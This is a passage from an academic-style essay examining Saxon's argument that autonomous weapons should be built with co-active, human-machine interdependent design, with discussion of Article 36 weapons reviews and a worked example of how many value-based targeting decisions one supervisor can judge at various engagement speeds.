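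Heller's other objections are stronger. He denies that anyone delegates a decision to an autonomous weapon, since the machine only carries out targeting rules that people gave it. If so, Saxon has no transfer of responsibility to object to. Heller also doubts that soldiers in a firefight think much about the meaning of killing, because most of them simply want to survive. Saxon's argument depends on soldiers reflecting when they make combat decisions, and his own sources are mixed on whether they do. Experience of war can evidently dull judgment as well as develop it, since a Union soldier he quotes in a footnote on trauma wrote in 1862 that "[m]en get hardened seeing so much misery".

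Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply to Heller without mentioning Saxon. They say that no criticism they know of depends on people in war being mostly good. They accept that machines do not decide as people do, but argue that it matters when a machine takes over a role that used to rely on human judgment. In their view, programming a weapon whose exact targets nobody can know in advance is different from deciding to kill at the moment of attack. Saxon could also give this answer, which fits his view that planners cannot foresee everything that will happen in battle.

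Schwarz and Renic also call the belief that autonomous weapons will morally outperform people "an article of faith". They point out that one of Heller's accuracy figures, nearly 95 per cent for recognising weapons, comes from a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls and hotels. This criticism of his evidence is fair, although machine vision is improving and they admit that the question is open. Saxon's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because he thinks people would lose something even if the machines performed well.

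Schwarz and Renic's most useful example for Saxon's argument is Project Maven, a US system that uses AI to nominate targets. They cite a report that people using it could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. A person working at that rate gets little practice at judging targets. The figure doesn't show that anyone's judgment has declined, but a study of people who do this work could test Saxon's prediction before any war between swarms.

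## Can teamwork between people and machines preserve judgment?

Saxon would let armed forces keep autonomous machines, but he wants engineers to build weapons so that people and machines depend on each other. He also wants the weapons to work slowly enough for people to think and obey the law. This approach, called co-active design, comes from robotics. In June 2014 Saxon interviewed two of the researchers behind it, Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. He thinks their approach would help weapons designers more than phrases such as "meaningful human control."

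### Where the idea comes from

Engineers have usually designed systems of people and robots by splitting a job into tasks and assigning each to a person or a robot. Some newer systems can reassign tasks during the job. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) reported from long experience with such systems that the main difficulty is knowing what to change and when. They also think that a list of who does what leaves out coordination, because what one partner should do often depends on what the other is doing at that moment.

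They therefore start from interdependence, by which they mean the relationships partners rely on to manage what they need from each other. A need is hard if the job cannot go ahead without help, as when a robot cannot open a door. It is soft if a partner could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning that it has started to rain. Meeting one need can also create another. A blind person relies on a guide dog to get around obstacles, and then needs a way to control where the dog goes.

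For this to work, the partners need three things from each other:

- **Observability:** each can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what it knows about the task and the surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each behaves regularly enough for the other to plan around it.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does, through orders, suggestions or warnings.

The supervisor of a swarm would need to see which targets the swarm was considering, know how it would behave if a civilian appeared, and be able to redirect or stop it. The swarm would also need some way to detect that she had missed a warning. Giving her too much information can be as big a problem as giving her too little.

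Designers work out what a particular team needs by breaking the job into steps and listing the abilities each step requires. They rate how well each partner could do each step and how much the others could help. A swarm might rate highly at calculating a blast radius but poorly at telling a fighter from a farmer, so the designers would look for ways to involve a person in making that distinction.

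In an earlier article, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues criticised the ten-level scale of automation that Saxon reproduces in his dissertation. In the version of level six they analyse, the computer informs the supervisor "in plenty of time to stop it". This implies that the supervisor is following the computer's work and can stop it, but the scale includes no stop function. They argue that people and machines "cannot simply divide up the work", because changing what one does changes what the other can do. For example, if a computer starts selecting actions without waiting for a request, the person no longer sees the options it considered.

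None of this work was about combat. The main example in the 2014 paper is the Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams from eight countries competed at three tasks meant to spur development of disaster-response robots. A disaster robot has no enemy trying to act faster than its operator, so success in the challenge is weak evidence that the method would work in a battle between swarms.

### What Saxon adds

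Saxon adopts the emphasis on teamwork. He argues that computers are better at collecting and filtering information, while people are better at recognising context and thinking creatively. Johnson told him that "for decisions that matter, human judgment is better and faster". That cannot be true of reaction times measured in microseconds, but it is more plausible for unusual situations, where a person may see at once what a machine would take a long time to work out or would get wrong.

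Saxon himself added the demand for slower weapons. Johnson and colleagues want teams to be more effective, efficient or robust, and those aims may or may not require a slower machine. If a person needs a minute to contribute, an engineer would ask whether the contribution justified the delay. Saxon wants the person to have that minute even if the team would win more often without her.

When a weapon is capable of firing by itself, human approval is required only if designers block it from firing without approval or commanders enforce a rule requiring it. Otherwise approval is optional, and a crew under attack could easily decide to do without it.

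Whether teamwork preserves human judgment depends heavily on what the machine does when its operator doesn't answer. Johnson and colleagues build on an earlier system in which a robot could ask its operator whether the objects ahead were rocks or something it could drive through. If the operator did not reply in time, the robot decided for itself. That is sensible for a robot crossing rough ground, but in a weapon it would give the machine the decisions Saxon wants people to keep, most often when the fighting was fastest. A weapon built to his standard would have to hold its fire until someone answered.

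### Who should do what

Saxon leaves proportionality and the final decisions on feasible precautions to people, since nobody can prove that a factory is worth a certain number of civilian lives. Experts disagree even about the general approach. The Red Cross commentary on the proportionality rule says incidental civilian losses should never be extensive. The Tallinn Manual, a study of the law of cyber warfare, says extensive losses can be lawful if the military advantage is great enough, and slight losses can be unlawful if the advantage is negligible.

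In his concluding chapter, Saxon adds decisions to use lethal force outside armed conflict to the human role, which already covered urban combat and prisoner-of-war camps. Machines may gather intelligence and fight at close quarters far from civilians. They may also calculate the expected damage of an attack and do routine work such as distributing food in detention centres.

This looks rather like the fixed division of labour that Johnson and colleagues warn against. It makes more sense as a list of the decisions in which people must be able to take part, with machines supplying much of the information they need. But then the quality of the human decision depends on the machine's work. Saxon would let machines combine the information that identifies people as friendly or enemy, despite his doubts about machine vision. If a machine miscounts the civilians, a commander who weighs civilian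 harm against military advantage still exercises her judgment, but about a situation that differs from the real one. She would need to see how uncertain the count was and what it was based on.

The case for leaving close-quarters combat to machines is also less clear than it seems. Soldiers do fight by reflex at that range, as Saxon says, but enemies also try to surrender there, face to face. In a footnote he quotes the historian John Keegan on the trenches of the First World War, where "a pacific shout from a dark dug-out" in a foreign language could be misunderstood. Saxon wants people involved mainly to balance competing values, which recognising a surrender does not require, but a mistake would still kill someone the law protects.

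At the end of the chapter on the law of war, Saxon writes that armed forces "should not field fully autonomous weapons". This is also in tension with his acceptance of their use in deserts and on the high seas, because a weapon that picks its own targets is autonomous wherever it does so. In his conclusions, however, he objects more narrowly to fully autonomous lethal weapons "when complex values are at stake".

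Saxon probably means to rule out only weapons that give people no way to intervene, so people could still leave a weapon alone during some missions. On this reading, a co-active weapon could attack warships by itself in an empty stretch of ocean, but it would need a working link to a supervisor in case a ferry appeared. If the enemy jammed the link, the weapon would become the kind he wants to forbid, unless it was designed to stop attacking when it lost contact.

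### How would a weapon know when to ask?

All of this assumes that a person or the machine notices when a value-based decision is needed. At high speed, the supervisor cannot review every attack, so the machine would have to identify the ones that require her judgment.

The dissertation comes closest to an answer in a footnote based on the interview with Johnson. Saxon describes "self-recognition", a machine's capacity to detect that it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for. The machine would then signal that it needs more human supervision. This would be useful, but it would not show whether a decision involves a question of values. A sandstorm might put a weapon outside its design conditions without raising such a question. A missile launcher next to an occupied house might be exactly the sort of target the weapon was built to recognise, but somebody would still have to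 decide whether destroying it was worth the danger to the family inside.

Designers could instead set a threshold, so that the weapon paused for a human decision whenever the estimated number of civilians harmed exceeded a certain number. This would miss some cases because, on the Tallinn Manual's view of proportionality, harm to one civilian can be excessive if the target hardly matters. The threshold would also have to account for military advantage, and a machine that could do that reliably would already be making much of the judgment Saxon wants to keep for people.

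A cruder rule would refer every attack in a city to a human supervisor and let the weapon act on its own at sea. This fits Saxon's habit of listing situations, and the supervisor would at least know in advance when she will be involved. But the rule would send her a great many cases in a city.

The people who write the rule gain a good deal of power over the outcome, whichever rule they choose. Johnson and colleagues make a similar point about a computer that only offers options. If it filters the options first and the person has no other way of knowing what they were, it is unclear whether the person or the computer is in charge. A supervisor who sees only the attacks a machine has marked as difficult is in the same position for all the other attacks.

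### Legal review before the weapons exist

To get such designs built, Saxon relies on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". He wants these reviews to begin when a weapon is only a concept, continue through development, testing and purchase, and resume at regular intervals after armed forces deploy it. Reviewers should examine the software as well as the munitions, with help from computer scientists and robotics engineers, and keep records of each modification. A state that buys a weapon should not rely on the manufacturer's promise that it is lawful.

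Saxon says reviewers "should insist" on a co-active design that leaves people to make complex, value-based decisions, such as those about proportionality. Insisting on this early makes sense because it is much easier to build a weapon around human decisions than to add them later.

The reviews have some weaknesses as a means of enforcement. By 2006, only nine states had told the Red Cross they had a procedure for reviewing weapons. That figure is old, but each state still judges its own weapons. Saxon also thought the duty to review weapons had not become customary law, which would bind states outside the Protocol. Schmitt and Thurnher, however, argue that the duty is generally considered to reflect custom. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but does review its weapons.

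More basically, reviewers compare a weapon with existing law, and no treaty mentions co-active design. If a swarm could be used lawfully in some places, a reviewer could approve it with restrictions. To reject it for lacking a co-active design, she would need a rule that requires one. Saxon argues that states already have a legal duty to ensure interdependence wherever people must weigh complex values. He bases this largely on human dignity, so a reviewer who did not accept his account of dignity could read the same law and approve the weapon. Reviewers would also need to know how slow a weapon must be, and Saxon sets no speed limit.

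### An invented example

An example with invented numbers helps show what a speed limit would have to do. Suppose a swarm proposes 50 attacks in 10 minutes, and its one supervisor needs 60 seconds to judge each one. She can judge only 10, so the other 40 must either wait or go ahead without her.

Now suppose only 8 of the 50 raise value-based questions, and the software refers those 8 to her and carries out the other 42 itself. She can judge all 8 with 8 minutes of work. Saxon would want people and machines to share the job in roughly this way.

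If the same 50 attacks and 8 difficult cases occur within 5 minutes, she can judge only 5 of the 8. The swarm must either carry out the other 3 without her judgment or hold its fire.

| Length of engagement | Time between difficult cases | Difficult cases she can judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 75 seconds | 8 of 8 |
| 8 minutes | 60 seconds | 8 of 8 |
| 5 minutes | 37.5 seconds | 5 of 8 |
| 1 minute | 7.5 seconds | 1 of 8 |
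| 30 seconds | 3.75 seconds | 0 of 8 |

The example assumes that the first difficult case arrives at the start and the rest at even intervals, that cases can wait in a queue, that every judgment takes exactly 60 seconds, and that the software sorts every case correctly. Most of these assumptions make the supervisor's task easier. If the difficult cases came in a cluster near the end, she would fall behind even in a 10-minute engagement. If the software missed 2 of the 8, the swarm would carry out those attacks without anyone knowing that they had needed a human decision. If the software was too cautious and also referred 4 easy cases, the supervisor would have 12 cases in 10 minutes and time for only 10.

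A minute is also very little time to weigh civilian lives, though people using Project Maven could reportedly approve targets even faster.

In his concluding chapter, Saxon concedes that with each increase in the weapons' speed, the benefits of co-active design "begin to recede", as the table illustrates. In the example, shortening the engagement from 10 minutes to 8 doesn't reduce the number of judgments the supervisor can make. Below 8 minutes, the supervisor can make one fewer judgment for each minute lost, and in an engagement of less than a minute, none at all. Saxon also warns that opportunities for co-active design may eventually be reduced "to very little or nothing".

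Armed forces could add supervisors. In the 5-minute engagement, two people would finish 7 of the 8 cases in time and the last one about 20 seconds late. But extra staff only let people make more judgments at once. Each judgment would still take as long, so even a hundred supervisors would be no use in an engagement that lasted 30 seconds.

The machine could also help the supervisor decide faster. If it collected the evidence and set out the alternatives so well that she needed only 30 seconds per case, she could judge all 8 cases in 5 minutes. This may be the most useful thing co-active design offers, because it uses the machine's speed to give people more opportunity to judge. The risk is automation bias, since a supervisor with a neat summary and 30 seconds to decide may simply accept the summary.

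The example also suggests that a reviewer could measure how many difficult decisions each supervisor faces in a given time. The swarm's computers can run at any speed, provided that the swarm does not produce difficult cases faster than its supervisors can judge them, and that it waits when they fall behind. A speed limit of this kind would apply to the rate of decisions per person rather than to the speed of the computers.

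### What if the enemy does not slow down?

The most serious objection to Saxon's remedy is that a side that makes its weapons wait for human judgment may lose to a side that does not. Saxon himself provides much of the support for this objection. He quotes a researcher's remark that the more control operators have, the less autonomous the systems can be, "which defeats the purpose". He also expects people to intervene less often when lives depend on the fastest possible reaction.

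How much waiting would weaken a force depends on where the fighting takes place. In the invented 5-minute engagement, the careful side holds back 3 of its 50 attacks, which might not decide the battle. In a city, perhaps 40 of the 50 would raise value-based questions. One supervisor could still judge only 5 of them, so the swarm would hold back 35 and lose most of its force. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to stay close to civilians. At sea, there might be almost no difficult cases, so waiting would make almost no difference. Saxon's remedy would therefore weaken a force most in urban combat, where he particularly wants people to decide.

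The careful side might not be at a disadvantage. Saxon points out that some computer scientists consider co-active design more effective, and he cites Paul Scharre's view that the future of combat lies in teams of people and machines. If they are right, armed forces will adopt such designs for their own reasons, but only for tasks where a person improves the result rather than just adding delay. The military case for teamwork and Saxon's moral case for it therefore support the same designs in slow or confusing fights, but not in very fast ones.

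Saxon needs law to restrain fast autonomous weapons, and he argues that it should serve broader purposes and not be "a slave to scientific or technological inevitability". An Article 36 review can restrain the state that carries it out, but it gives that state no assurance about its enemy's weapons. Two rivals that both preferred slower swarms might still build fast ones, because neither could be sure the other would choose slower ones too.

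An agreement between them would be hard to check. Outsiders can count missiles, but the time a swarm waits for an answer is a software setting that its owner could change just before a war. Saxon cites a related warning from the 2015 UN talks that developers can redesign technology to get around highly specific restrictions. A vague rule would be harder to evade on a technicality, but it would bring back the arguments about meaning that led him to look for a design solution.
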